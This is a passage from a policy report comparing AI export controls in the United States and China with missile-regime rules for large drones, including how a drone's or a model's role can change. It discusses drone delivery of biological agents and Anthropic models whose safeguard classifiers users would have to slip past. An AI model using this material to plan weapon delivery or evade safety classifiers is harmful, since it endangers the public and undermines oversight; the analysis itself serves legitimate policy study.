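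The first test uses the same figure as the American rule that BIS was about to delete. The second measures the size of the finished model, which is also only a rough sign of what it can do. The third concerns ability directly, but it depends on what other developers release. A model could leave the top ten without becoming less capable, much as a closed American model could have dropped out of 4E091 when someone published a better one. The Ministry of Commerce seems to accept such changes. In CCTV News's (央视新闻) *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced.

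According to Rong, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but the ranking test would cover it because it is in the global top ten. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 would clearly be restricted in practice, because it is a closed model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are already in the public domain, so the announcement exempts them.

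A separate set of entries depends on the data used to train a model. The draft would prohibit exports of models that developers trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and then used to provide services. It would restrict exports of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class. Yuyuan Tantian's (玉渊谭天) *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a state-media account, explains that these limits would apply whatever the model's size. A small model that only forecasts electricity demand could therefore be banned from export because of its training data. The concern is presumably that a foreign owner could extract sensitive information from the weights, which would apply regardless of the model's role or general capability.

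#### Agents, and a ban that depends on use

The draft treats agents separately from models. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software. Rong reports that agent technology would be restricted if it reaches any one of these levels:

- in planning, it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps;
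- in teamwork, at least 60 agents can work at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and reaching at least 85% consistency;
- in tool use, it supports at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

These are measurements of performance, so they are closer to the missile regime's range and payload than training compute is. They also cover much ordinary office work. An agent that books travel for a large company might well need 20 steps and a long list of tools, and would then be restricted on the same terms as one that plans cyberattacks.

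The draft would turn the restriction into a ban for agents that reach the performance levels and are "specially or mainly" used in critical information infrastructure, defence, core government work or other highly sensitive settings. Yuyuan Tantian concludes more generally that where a technology is used, and for whom, determines how strictly China will regulate it. Of the four measures, this is the clearest case of a government classifying an AI system by role. Role alone would not trigger the ban, however, because a weak agent in a defence ministry would not meet the performance condition.

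The sensitive uses appear to be China's own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), another state-media account, describes the banned agents as ones that "serve key national information infrastructure". If that reading is right, the ban protects systems that already run Chinese ministries and power grids, because a foreign owner could study them for weaknesses. It would not stop a foreign army from buying a general-purpose agent and giving it military work, though the ordinary licence requirement might. Chinese officials can also verify the agents' role more easily than they could for a foreign buyer, because they can check what their own ministries use.

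As in the missile regime, a model's role can make its treatment stricter but not looser. The developer of the travel-booking agent would still have to apply for a licence and argue in the application that the agent is harmless.

Two other entries classify technology by function. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. The difference makes sense for specialised tools, because defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them but have less use for code that keeps changing to escape detection. It is much less clear how the two entries would apply to a general-purpose model that can do both, since nobody built it specifically for either.

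#### What counts as sending a model abroad

The Chinese ministry has answered the question that remained in dispute over the Anthropic order. Its spokesperson told the Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers would count as an export, but letting the customer use it through an API, app or website would not, nor would putting a lightweight version on a device. A company that runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad could get a licence automatically, because the ministry considers the risk fairly easy to control.

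Control over the copy therefore matters a good deal in the draft, as it did in the Diffusion Rule, but the treatment of open-weight models is inconsistent with this. Models already published are exempt, and developers who want to publish a restricted model in future would get automatic licences more or less as soon as they file. A Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to sell the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model privately to one foreign bank, but approval would be almost automatic if it published the same weights for everyone, including the bank.

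That result makes more sense if China wants not only to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, but also to keep valuable technology under Chinese ownership while encouraging the world to use Chinese models. The ministry's stated reasons include the danger that armed groups or other malicious actors could obtain AI attack tools. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to China's competition with the United States. Rong traces much of the draft to Manus, an agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, a sale Chinese regulators prohibited in April 2026. A control on ownership would have applied directly to that sale, whatever the agent's capability.

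The announcement's registration rule is already binding. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register first with the Ministry of Commerce. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control. Exporters must give the destination, recipient, expected price and intended use, so the ministry is collecting information about role even where the draft would classify by size. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the catalogue still appears to be a draft as of early December.

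### Remote access to chips

The American rule of November 2026 controls the computing that foreign companies use to build and run models, but not the models themselves. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets remote use of chips, which earlier chip controls did not fully cover. A Chinese company that needs a licence to buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in a data centre in another country. The chips never enter China, and the company receives only the results of its computations.

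BIS dealt with this by attaching the licence requirement to the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre already has the chips and later begins to supply such a customer on that scale, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS treats the rental as a new end use for a controlled chip, so it does not have to establish that renting out computing time is an export.

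Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, either in one data centre or across several that are linked to work as a unit. An operator that provides Chinese companies with 7 million TPP at each of two sites needs a licence if the sites share resources and balance their workloads, because the total is 14 million. If the sites operate independently, neither reaches the threshold.

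The threshold of 12 million TPP is low compared with what frontier training requires. A TPP of 4,800 is enough to put a chip under the strictest American chip entry, and 2,500 such chips would reach the threshold. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running continuously at peak speed, would need more than four years to complete the 10^26 operations that defined a controlled model under 4E091. BIS mentions running advanced models as well as training them, which may be why it set the threshold so low.

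The amount of computing that BIS considers dangerous also depends on the customer. Under the Diffusion Rule, an eligible buyer in a country without an arms embargo could have received up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year under a licence exception, because BIS thought that quantity posed no significant risk to national security. The new rule requires a licence for less than half as much computing when the customer is Chinese. One figure counts yearly shipments and the other a level of access, but the gap still suggests that BIS gives the customer's identity as much weight as what the computing could do.

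The headquarters test also differs from the test in the Anthropic order. A Chinese engineer employed by a company in Texas would have lost access to Fable 5 in June but does not trigger the chip rule. A German subsidiary of a Chinese parent triggers it even if everyone who works there is German. A system's role matters mainly because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. Applications from everyone else are reviewed case by case, and data centres already supplying large volumes to such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

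The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

The new rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout, which may mislead readers. According to a footnote, the term replaces "Artificial Intelligence" under Executive Order 14434, so an "SI model" in the rule is any AI model, regardless of capability.

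Now that BIS has deleted 4E091, the Commerce Control List appears to contain no entry written for the weights of general-purpose models. The controls on missile technology and the catch-all rules still apply to weights, however, and the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one Anthropic received. Just Security notes that such letters have often come before broader public restrictions. Of these four measures, only the Chinese draft still contains the threshold of 10^26 operations that American officials wrote in January 2025.

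## Three views on what a control should look at

Since 2025 governments have used or proposed several triggers for controls on AI, including training compute, a place in the world's top ten, a user's nationality and the setting where an agent works. Choosing among them requires deciding what a control should be based on, which specialists in missiles and drones have debated for more than twenty years. Some would control a system for what it can do, whatever its job. Others would base controls on its job and its buyer, and a third group would keep a technical test but redraw it to cover only the systems that pose the danger. Each position has a rough counterpart in the debate about AI, though the pairing is an interpretation, since these writers on drones do not discuss AI models and the writers on AI do not rely on drones.

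### Controlling what a system can do

Richard Speier helped design and negotiate the missile regime while at the Pentagon. Soon after armed Predators were first used in combat, he and Dennis Gormley, a specialist in cruise missiles, defended the strict treatment of large drones. Gormley and Speier (2003), in *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles*, started from the "inherent capability" of unmanned aircraft to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A Category I drone can carry a nuclear weapon, or enough chemical or biological agent that uncertain weather hardly matters to the attacker. Its owner can also trade some payload for decoys, or for extra fuel to fly low and approach from an unexpected direction.

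Drones are especially suitable for biological weapons because their steady, level flight lets them release an agent along a line. Gormley and Speier cite modelling in which this makes the lethal area at least ten times that of a ballistic missile. They add that perhaps 10% of a load of liquid anthrax would survive the impact of an Iraqi-style missile, while an aircraft with a spray tank could release nearly all of it.

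This argument applies whatever the aircraft carried when it was new. Gormley and Speier accepted that buyers wanted large drones to use force more precisely, which they called "just the opposite of a mass destruction threat". But they feared that the drone trade would become a route to cruise missiles, and that controls on the rest of Category I would weaken too, probably starting with space launch vehicles, which share their technology with ballistic missiles. They thought governments should work within the existing rules, since these already allowed rare exceptions.

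Van Diepen (2018), in *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event*, developed the worry about precedent. Vann Van Diepen had worked on the regime and on American missile policy for some 22 years. People who wanted looser rules for drones pointed out that large drones were taking over the work of crewed aircraft in ordinary wars. Van Diepen observed that missiles were doing the same. China had large numbers of ballistic missiles above the regime's threshold for conventional tasks that other forces commonly give to crewed aircraft. Iran seemed to be following, and he expected North Korea to do so before long. His argument runs roughly like this:

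1. Members of the regime relax the rule for large drones because these have ordinary military uses.
2. Large ballistic and cruise missiles acquire ordinary military uses too, including for American allies that nobody suspects of wanting weapons of mass destruction.
3. Sellers and buyers of those missiles ask for the same treatment on the same ground.
4. Members who accepted that ground for drones find it hard to reject for missiles.

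The argument is strong against an exception based on ordinary military use, but weaker against one based on a feature missiles lack, such as being able to land and fly again. Van Diepen said that changes for drones would have "implications, if not set precedents", but he did not claim that the precedent would be decisive. He called the need for change "debatable" and declined to offer a solution of his own. His warning is perhaps best read as a reason to choose the basis for an exception carefully.

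He also said the threshold makes it easier to persuade other countries to investigate and stop shipments, because members agree that Category I systems are inherently capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction. If the rule depended on each buyer's intentions, diplomats would presumably have to argue every case from the beginning.

#### Selling the flights and keeping the drone

Gormley and Speier sketched an exception for some unarmed drones, as a "last, reluctant resort". It would have covered aircraft designed for recovery and re-use and not specially designed to deliver weapons. By the time the sale was complete, the buyer would also have needed working equipment to fly and recover the aircraft and to receive and analyse its data. The aim was to make a surveillance drone much more expensive than a cruise missile, so that a country could afford far fewer of them. This is a test of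 role, but it relies on costly equipment that an inspector could see rather than on the buyer's word alone.

Gormley and Speier preferred instead that the supplier keep, maintain and fly the drone, while the customer chose where it went and received the pictures. An Israeli company already sold surveillance to the Israeli Air Force by the hour. If a customer insisted on owning the hardware, they would have taken that as a strong sign of bad intentions, as with a state that refuses to buy uranium enrichment as a service. They conceded that some knowledge useful for cruise missiles would leak anyway.

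Access to an AI model through an API resembles this arrangement, although the comparison is this report's own. A drone service gives its customer only pictures, but an API might give its customer working attack software. Withholding the system itself therefore reduces the danger less for a model than for a drone, unless the provider's safeguards hold.

#### Capabilities that nobody can recall

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the case for applying the same view to AI. Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, wrote it three days after the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Under what he calls a capability-based approach, a model needs control if it has a sensitive capability, even if similar models are already available elsewhere. The main argument for this approach is that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated".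 A government that waits for proof that a model offers adversaries something new may get that proof too late to act.

The argument applies most clearly to weights, which a provider cannot take back. It applies less well to hosted models, since Anthropic was able to cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But users keep the answers they have already received and may have used them to train a copy.

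Hoefer does not fully endorse the capability-based approach. He warns that nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive, so the approach could cover almost all of them. He also expects agencies to lean towards it, whether or not it is the better policy, because it is much easier to administer than a comparison with everything adversaries already have.

#### Compute as a cheap first filter

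Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive, which is the main reason for looking at training compute first. Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, made this case for safety regulation rather than export control in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that more training compute tends to reduce a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts data, that lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and that greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Because each of these links is imperfect, they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

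They favoured training compute because it has practical advantages that better measures lack. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can help verify it without seeing the model. A developer using a given training method cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. It also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented computing and 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments.

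Under their two-stage proposal, a model above the threshold gets regulators' attention and its developer tests it, and the results then largely determine the restrictions. A few precautions could apply from the start, provided that developers could have them lifted by showing they were unnecessary. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that testing every model instead would burden start-ups most and waste thousands of tests on models that foreseeably pose no such risk.

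Heim and Koessler's reasoning supports something milder than Category I. They wanted crude measures to trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying the government, rather than a strong presumption of denial. The American Diffusion Rule, which required a licence, fell somewhere between the two. A government could accept their whole argument and still think it wrong to refuse an export because of a FLOP count.

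Heim has since qualified the case. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study he co-wrote for the European Commission, reports that the link between compute and capability has weakened because developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers and by training it on data from other models. The study recommends using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, reviewing the threshold twice a year, and raising the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls compute measures "increasingly unreliable proxies" for capability and suggests paying more attention to applications and organisations. These later studies suggest that a compute threshold can identify the leading models at a given moment but is a poor way to define a fixed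 level of danger.

### Controlling the job and the buyer

Horowitz (2017), a political scientist writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the missile regime puts drones in the wrong class. When its founders wrote the rule, he says, most drones were either targets on one-way flights or surveillance craft with a very short range. Modern drones take off, do their work and land, and the Global Hawk carries much of the same surveillance equipment as the crewed U-2 spy plane. Horowitz admits that somebody could put a nuclear weapon on a drone and crash it into a city, but the same is true of crewed aircraft, which the regime exempts.

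He therefore proposed to exempt drones as well, perhaps with a separate export agreement. He thought the 500 kg threshold meant little for a modern drone, whose military value depends more on whether its owner can analyze large amounts of surveillance data. Oddly, the rule also made it harder for the United States to sell a NATO ally an unarmed Reaper drone than an F-35 fighter.

Horowitz's exemption would cover both armed and unarmed drones, so it does not separate surveillance from attack. It relies on role only in the sense of the designer's purpose, separating aircraft built to return from missiles built to hit a target. Officials would consider the buyer and the intended mission later, when they reviewed the sale as they would the sale of a fighter jet. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has taken roughly this approach to drones since September 2025.

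Horowitz also worried about precedent, but he drew the opposite conclusion from Van Diepen's because he feared the effect of making exceptions to the rule rather than the effect of changing it. In his view, as long as drones and missiles share a category, a government that sells surveillance drones to its allies gives another member an excuse to sell ballistic missiles. Both fears are plausible, and which risk is greater probably depends on how many exceptions governments would make under the existing rule.

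Heather Penney's paper for the Mitchell Institute (2020) reached a similar conclusion and proposed a quicker way to act on it. Penney wanted the US Congress to define drones as aircraft by statute, which would take priority over the regime's voluntary guidelines in American decisions and would not require consensus among its members. The institute is part of the Air Force Association, a non-profit whose corporate members include makers of military aircraft, so some of the association's backers stood to gain from the change.

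The paper's comparisons are still useful. Thirteen countries had the F-35 at the time, and it had stealth materials, engine parts and data links that would have come under the missile rules on a drone. Officials considering a drone sale had to explain in a Pentagon questionnaire why a crewed aircraft could not do the job. Penney took this as a sign that the Pentagon saw the two as substitutes. She also described a practical problem caused by refusing drone sales. One ally's drone could not share data with the American Reaper, so its crew had to pass on the position of a moving truck by telephone, and the Americans could not find the truck in city traffic.

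These comparisons show that the regime treats similar aircraft differently, but the need for consistency doesn't settle which treatment is right. If a crewed bomber and a large drone can deliver the same weapon, one could equally argue for restricting both. Horowitz answers that crewed aircraft are everywhere and no export regime could contain them. The case for exempting drones therefore rests partly on how far they have already spread and partly on what they are for.

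#### Naming the dangerous uses of AI

For AI, Brockmann's backgrounder for SIPRI comes closest to this view. He suggests that states say more clearly which end uses of AI should trigger export controls, and which deserve especially strict ones, such as building a model into a fully autonomous weapon. Exporters have clear guidance only for some uses. The rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons already set out when governments should refuse a licence, but nothing comparable exists for AI that selects targets or helps commanders make decisions, despite years of discussion.

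Brockmann also has a practical reason for looking at use. Many developers sell off-the-shelf models designed for a wide variety of tasks, and some of those models will end up in military systems. He thinks controlling every transfer of them would seriously disrupt trade and AI development. A control on named uses would not affect most sales. He would combine it with stricter military end-use controls for high-risk destinations and new list entries for a few sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. Those entries would include technical parameters, so he does not rely on role alone.

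The European Union's AI Act is an example of a law that lists uses. It bans some practices and puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies largely by their intended purpose. A model that answers questions about lost luggage would not normally be high-risk, but it would be if an airline used it to choose whom to hire. Heim and Koessler support this part of the Act, although they also defend compute thresholds. They point out that unfairness in hiring, education or public services comes largely from how people apply a model, so the amount of computation used to train it is usually the wrong test.

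The Act classifies products by role, but it also classifies the general-purpose models underneath them by capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose a systemic risk, whatever product the model ends up in.

The Act has limits as a precedent for export control, however. It regulates systems on the European market, where authorities can inspect and fine companies, but an exporting government has much less power over a buyer abroad. It also excludes systems exclusively for military use, which are the ones export officials worry about most.

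### Keeping a technical test but narrowing it

Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, thought the drone rule needed a speed threshold as well as those for range and payload. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) explains a proposal that the United States first made to the regime in 2018. Drones above the range and payload thresholds would have received the milder Category II treatment if their maximum speed was below 800 km/h. Cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and advanced combat drones would have stayed under the strict rule. The other members did not reach consensus, and in July 2020 the United States adopted the speed test as national policy.

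Ford accepted that the regime should control aircraft according to what they can do, but he argued that range and payload no longer identified the aircraft most likely to carry a nuclear weapon. He thought the old rule kept responsible governments out of a growing and mostly harmless market and left it to the least careful sellers. He also thought that a regime unable to adapt might eventually break.

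He also compared the presumption of denial to the presumption of innocence, which prosecutors can overcome with evidence. Slower drones would still have gone through case-by-case review. Buyers would have given assurances about how they would use the drones, and could not have armed an unarmed drone without American permission. The proposal therefore used a technical test to determine whether a sale started with a presumption of denial, and the buyer's role and record to decide whether to approve it.

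Whether the strict rule covers the Global Hawk depends on the exact speed limit chosen. The Mitchell Institute's paper gives the aircraft's top speed as 630 km/h, which would put it well below Ford's limit. Penney expected American diplomats to offer 600 km/h next, and that limit would have kept the Global Hawk subject to the strict rule. A difference of 30 km/h in top speed can have little effect on whether an aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon.

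Penney objected to the speed test because an aircraft's indicated airspeed changes with altitude and weather. Ford's definition largely avoids this problem because it uses true speed with no wind in a standard atmosphere. Penney's deeper objection was that drones are aircraft at any speed. The Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* similarly argues that no adjustment to speed, range or payload would fix the regime.

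Gormley and Speier's older work suggests that slow drones are more dangerous than Ford allowed. They noted that expensive airborne radars filter out slow objects near the ground to avoid overloading their displays. Slow, steady flight is also no handicap for spraying a biological agent. Speed therefore seems most useful for identifying aircraft that could carry a nuclear weapon through strong air defences, and least useful for identifying those that could carry out a biological attack on a city without such defences.

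Ford himself warned that time can damage "even the wisest set of standards" if they depend on fixed technical parameters. A speed limit is also a fixed parameter, so it would presumably need revision too.

#### What a model adds

In the AI debate, the main proposal for narrowing the test is what Hoefer calls an incremental-risk approach. Officials would ask whether a model lets an adversary do materially more than it could with what is already available elsewhere. If similar capabilities are widespread, controlling one more model burdens its developer and customers while denying adversaries very little. Controls would be rare and would focus on new capabilities. Hoefer reads Anthropic's response to the June order as an argument of this kind, because the company said other deployed models could do what had alarmed the government.

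Suppose a new model completes 70 of 100 test tasks in breaking into computers. A government that controls any model able to complete 50 would require a licence to export it. Under an incremental-risk test, officials would also need to know how many tasks the best model already available to adversaries completes. If it completes 65, they would then have to judge how much risk the other five add. Breaking into five ordinary websites would add little, but breaking into five power-station control systems could add a great deal.

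The result depends heavily on what counts as already available. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS compared closed models with the best open-weight model, which anyone can run and which cannot be withdrawn. Anthropic's comparison was with other deployed models, some of which may be hosted by companies that the same government could also restrict. A rival's hosted model is weaker evidence than an open-weight model that control is pointless, because officials could control both hosted models.

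A series of small steps could also defeat the test. If each new model is only slightly better than what adversaries have, officials may approve every one. Each approval then improves what adversaries have, so the next model also looks like a small addition. Officials could guard against this by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed earlier date as well as with the current market, though that earlier comparison would gradually turn into an ordinary capability test.

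Hoefer doubts that agencies have the technical knowledge for such comparisons, which require an up-to-date picture of models worldwide. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does test frontier models before release, in some cases with their safeguards removed. But Hoefer finds no published standard that links the results to particular restrictions.

Ford's speed test and the incremental-risk test have a similar aim, but only the second test's result can change when a competitor releases a better product. A closer AI equivalent of the speed test would be a limit on measured skill at one dangerous task, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Heim and Koessler recommend something like this for their second stage. The closer drone equivalent of incremental risk is Horowitz's argument that other suppliers will sell the aircraft anyway.

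### The analogy, premise by premise

Drawing a lesson for AI models from the Global Hawk requires accepting a chain of premises. Several come from the regime's documents or the specialists above, but the later ones depend on an analogy that these specialists do not make.

1. *The missile regime classifies complete drones by range and payload, almost regardless of role.* The Annex settles this, apart from minor exceptions such as the entry for sprayers.

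2. *The rule therefore restricts aircraft that pose little danger.* Horowitz and Ford believe this, and Gormley and Speier do not. The Global Hawk's lack of weapons is evidence about its present job. Whether it is also evidence of low danger depends on how easily an owner could change that job.

3. *A threshold for AI models would be the same kind of rule.* This is doubtful for training compute, which is several uncertain steps away from any harm, whereas carrying a heavy load over a long distance is itself part of what the regime fears. A threshold for measured performance would be a closer match, but testers would have to choose the tasks and might not discover everything that a model can do.

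4. *A product's role is to its model what a drone's mission is to its airframe.* The analogy is probably weakest here. A drone has one physical payload at a time, and changing it takes tools, parts and usually a visit to a hangar. A general-purpose model has no fixed role to change. The same weights can answer an airline's customers and write attack software for someone else in the same minute. "Harmless in its role" can therefore describe the airline's product, with its instructions and safeguards, but it cannot describe the weights underneath.

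5. *Exporting a model is like exporting an aircraft.* A country that buys one Global Hawk has one Global Hawk. A country that obtains a model's weights can make as many copies as its computers will run. In that respect the sale of weights is more like the sale of a drone factory, which the regime's Guidelines forbid outright. API access is more like Gormley and Speier's surveillance flights. A single rule for "exports of AI models" would combine two transactions that the drone debate treats very differently.

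6. *The buyer gains a comparable ability to do harm.* A large drone is only a means of delivery, and its owner still needs a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon to put on it. Some uses of AI are similar, since someone who gets advice about a pathogen still needs a laboratory. Attack software is different, because the model may supply the weapon and the skill to use it together.

7. *An exception for one kind of system would spread to others.* Van Diepen's version of this depends on 35 governments that share a standard and watch how the others apply it. No such group exists for AI models. Hoefer expects precedents to build up in another way, as one government's separate enforcement decisions harden into something like a rule. An exception for the weights behind a customer-service product would need no precedent to spread, because the buyer would already have everything else that the model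 can do.

These failures support different views. The failure of the fourth premise weakens the case for releasing weights because of the buyer's intended use. The failure of the third weakens the case for treating 10^26 operations as the equivalent of 500 kg and 300 km. The failure of the fifth suggests that a drone-style rule could be too lenient for weights and too strict for hosted access.

### Where the views part

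Four questions of fact explain much of the disagreement, and there is evidence on each from both drones and AI.

- *How easily does a role change?* If an owner can quickly turn a surveillance drone into a weapon, or a help-desk model into a hacking tool, then a licence that depends on role gives little protection. Gormley and Speier's position relies on conversion being feasible. Horowitz accepts that it is, but thinks it matters no more for a drone than for a crewed aircraft.
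- *How well do thresholds track danger?* Supporters of capability controls can tolerate a crude threshold if it misses few dangerous systems. Ford and the supporters of incremental-risk tests think that the usual thresholds catch too many harmless ones. Any number can err in both directions at once.
- *Can anyone check a role?* Brockmann's proposal is useful only if officials or exporters can find out what a buyer intends and what the buyer later does. The answer may be quite different for an aircraft on a runway, a model behind an API and a file of weights on a private computer.
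- *What do other suppliers do?* Horowitz, Ford and Anthropic all argue that a refusal achieves little when the buyer can go elsewhere. Van Diepen's reply for missiles is that the regime made Category I programmes slower and more expensive, and persuaded some countries not to start them. Whether a control on AI models could do the same depends on how soon a buyer could get a comparable model from someone else.

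## How easily a harmless system can be turned to another use

How much work it takes to change a system's role after the sale is largely an engineering question, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about both drones and AI models.

### Arming a surveillance drone

The Predator is the best-known conversion. The Air Force began work on arming it in 2000 and test-fired a Hellfire missile from one in February 2001. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by that October. The airframe stayed much the same. A Hellfire weighs about 50 kg and steers towards a spot of laser light, so the aircraft mainly needed mountings for two missiles, wiring to fire them and a laser to mark the target.

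The Air Force armed the Predator under unusually favourable conditions. It had test ranges, the manufacturer's cooperation and a suitable missile already in its stores, and a foreign buyer might have none of these. Each aircraft also needed its own modifications. According to Gormley and Speier, the Air Force had only about 50 Predators in November 2002, and only a small percentage could fire Hellfire missiles.

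Finding and watching a target is arguably harder than striking it, and the Predator could already do this before it carried a missile. It was valuable as a weapon because it could watch a place for 24 hours or more and then strike at once. Even an unarmed drone could contribute to an attack. Gormley and Speier describe how video from Predators and Global Hawks in Afghanistan went by satellite to command centres and to controllers on the ground, who could pass targets' positions to aircraft carrying guided bombs. The Global Hawk therefore helped with air strikes without any conversion, and its role is harmless only in that another aircraft drops the bomb.

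### Delivering a weapon of mass destruction

The arming of the Predator doesn't show that a surveillance drone can deliver a nuclear warhead, because two Hellfires weigh only about 100 kg, a fifth of the missile regime's payload threshold. To deliver a nuclear warhead, an aircraft needs enough lift to carry it, a mechanism to arm and detonate it, and navigation good enough to reach the target. A Global Hawk already has the lift and the navigation, so a state with a warhead of the right size might need fairly little further work to convert one.

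Lift is probably the hardest of these properties to add after a sale. An owner can replace a camera with a bomb, but making a Predator carry 500 kg would mean building a substantially different aircraft. This supports the missile regime's approach of basing its threshold on lift, which a buyer cannot easily change, rather than on what the aircraft is carrying.

Chemical and biological weapons can need much less lift. Gormley and Speier thought many states and some terrorist groups could acquire crude aircraft to deliver them. They put the cost of turning a kit aeroplane into an armed drone at about $50,000, compared with $200,000 for a land-attack cruise missile and $2 million to $5 million for each Patriot missile fired to stop one. Companies could legally sell flight-management systems designed to make small crewed aircraft fly themselves. Gormley (2003), in *New developments in unmanned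 air vehicles and land-attack cruise missiles*, writes that old anti-ship missiles could also be converted. Early models have bulky airframes, and he thought China's HY-2 and HY-4 could become land-attack missiles with ranges of at least 500 to 700 km.

Much of this was a forecast. Gormley and Speier's most striking example was a New Zealand engineer who was trying to build a cruise missile in his garage for less than $5,000 but had not finished it. They also cite 43 cases in which terrorist groups had "threatened, developed or actually utilized" remote-controlled delivery systems. Because that count combines threats with attacks, we can infer little from it about how often anyone succeeded.

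Their main example of a state was Iraq. In the 1980s it had a programme to turn the Mirach 600, an Italian drone, into a cruise missile. Later it converted the L-29, a Czech training aircraft, into a drone that could in theory fly more than 600 km, with a spray tank reported to hold 300 litres. Colin Powell, then the US secretary of state, said in his February 2003 speech making the case for war that Iraq had since abandoned the L-29 for a drone of its own design, but much of that speech turned out to be wrong. Iraq's record is reasonable evidence that a state with a modest aircraft industry can turn a piloted aeroplane into a drone, but much weaker evidence that it can then spray a biological agent effectively.

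The war in Ukraine has provided firmer evidence on range. In December 2022 Ukraine appears to have struck two air bases deep inside Russia with converted Tu-141s, which are Soviet-era jet reconnaissance drones. In April 2024 it flew what looked like a converted A-22, a two-seat light aircraft, more than 1,000 km to attack an industrial site in Tatarstan. Both types of aircraft carried ordinary explosives. These cases suggest that Gormley and Speier were right about the basic engineering, including the use of light aircraft. They do not show that an amateur could do the same, because Ukraine has an experienced aerospace industry.

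The evidence on conversion supports strict rules for large drones mainly for nuclear weapons, where a heavy payload matters and kit aeroplanes are a poor substitute. If an attacker can build a delivery system for a biological weapon from a $50,000 kit, refusing to sell that attacker a Global Hawk removes only one of many routes. Gormley reports that at least 40 countries had produced more than 600 types of drone by the early 2000s, and that nearly 80% of these could fly more than 300 km. Most were presumably too small for Category I.

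### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic launched one AI model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run important infrastructure received Mythos 5.

Most of the difference comes from classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and that in the rest Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. Fable 5 made no progress in the company's tests of hacking ability, but in those tests the classifiers were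 set to block requests outright and nobody was trying to evade them.

Anthropic can also adjust the safeguards for particular customers. It planned to give selected biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are also two configurations "sharing identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

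#### A different role or an operating restriction

Export officials ignore a drone's operating restrictions when they measure its range. If they also ignored Fable 5's safeguards, they would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one item and classify it by what Mythos 5 can do.

That would be the right result for a sale of the weights, because anyone who bought or stole Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5, apart from any trained refusals. It is less convincing for hosted access. A drone's owner can ignore the manual, but Fable 5's customers hold neither the model nor the classifiers, so they can't switch the classifiers off and have to find requests that get past them.

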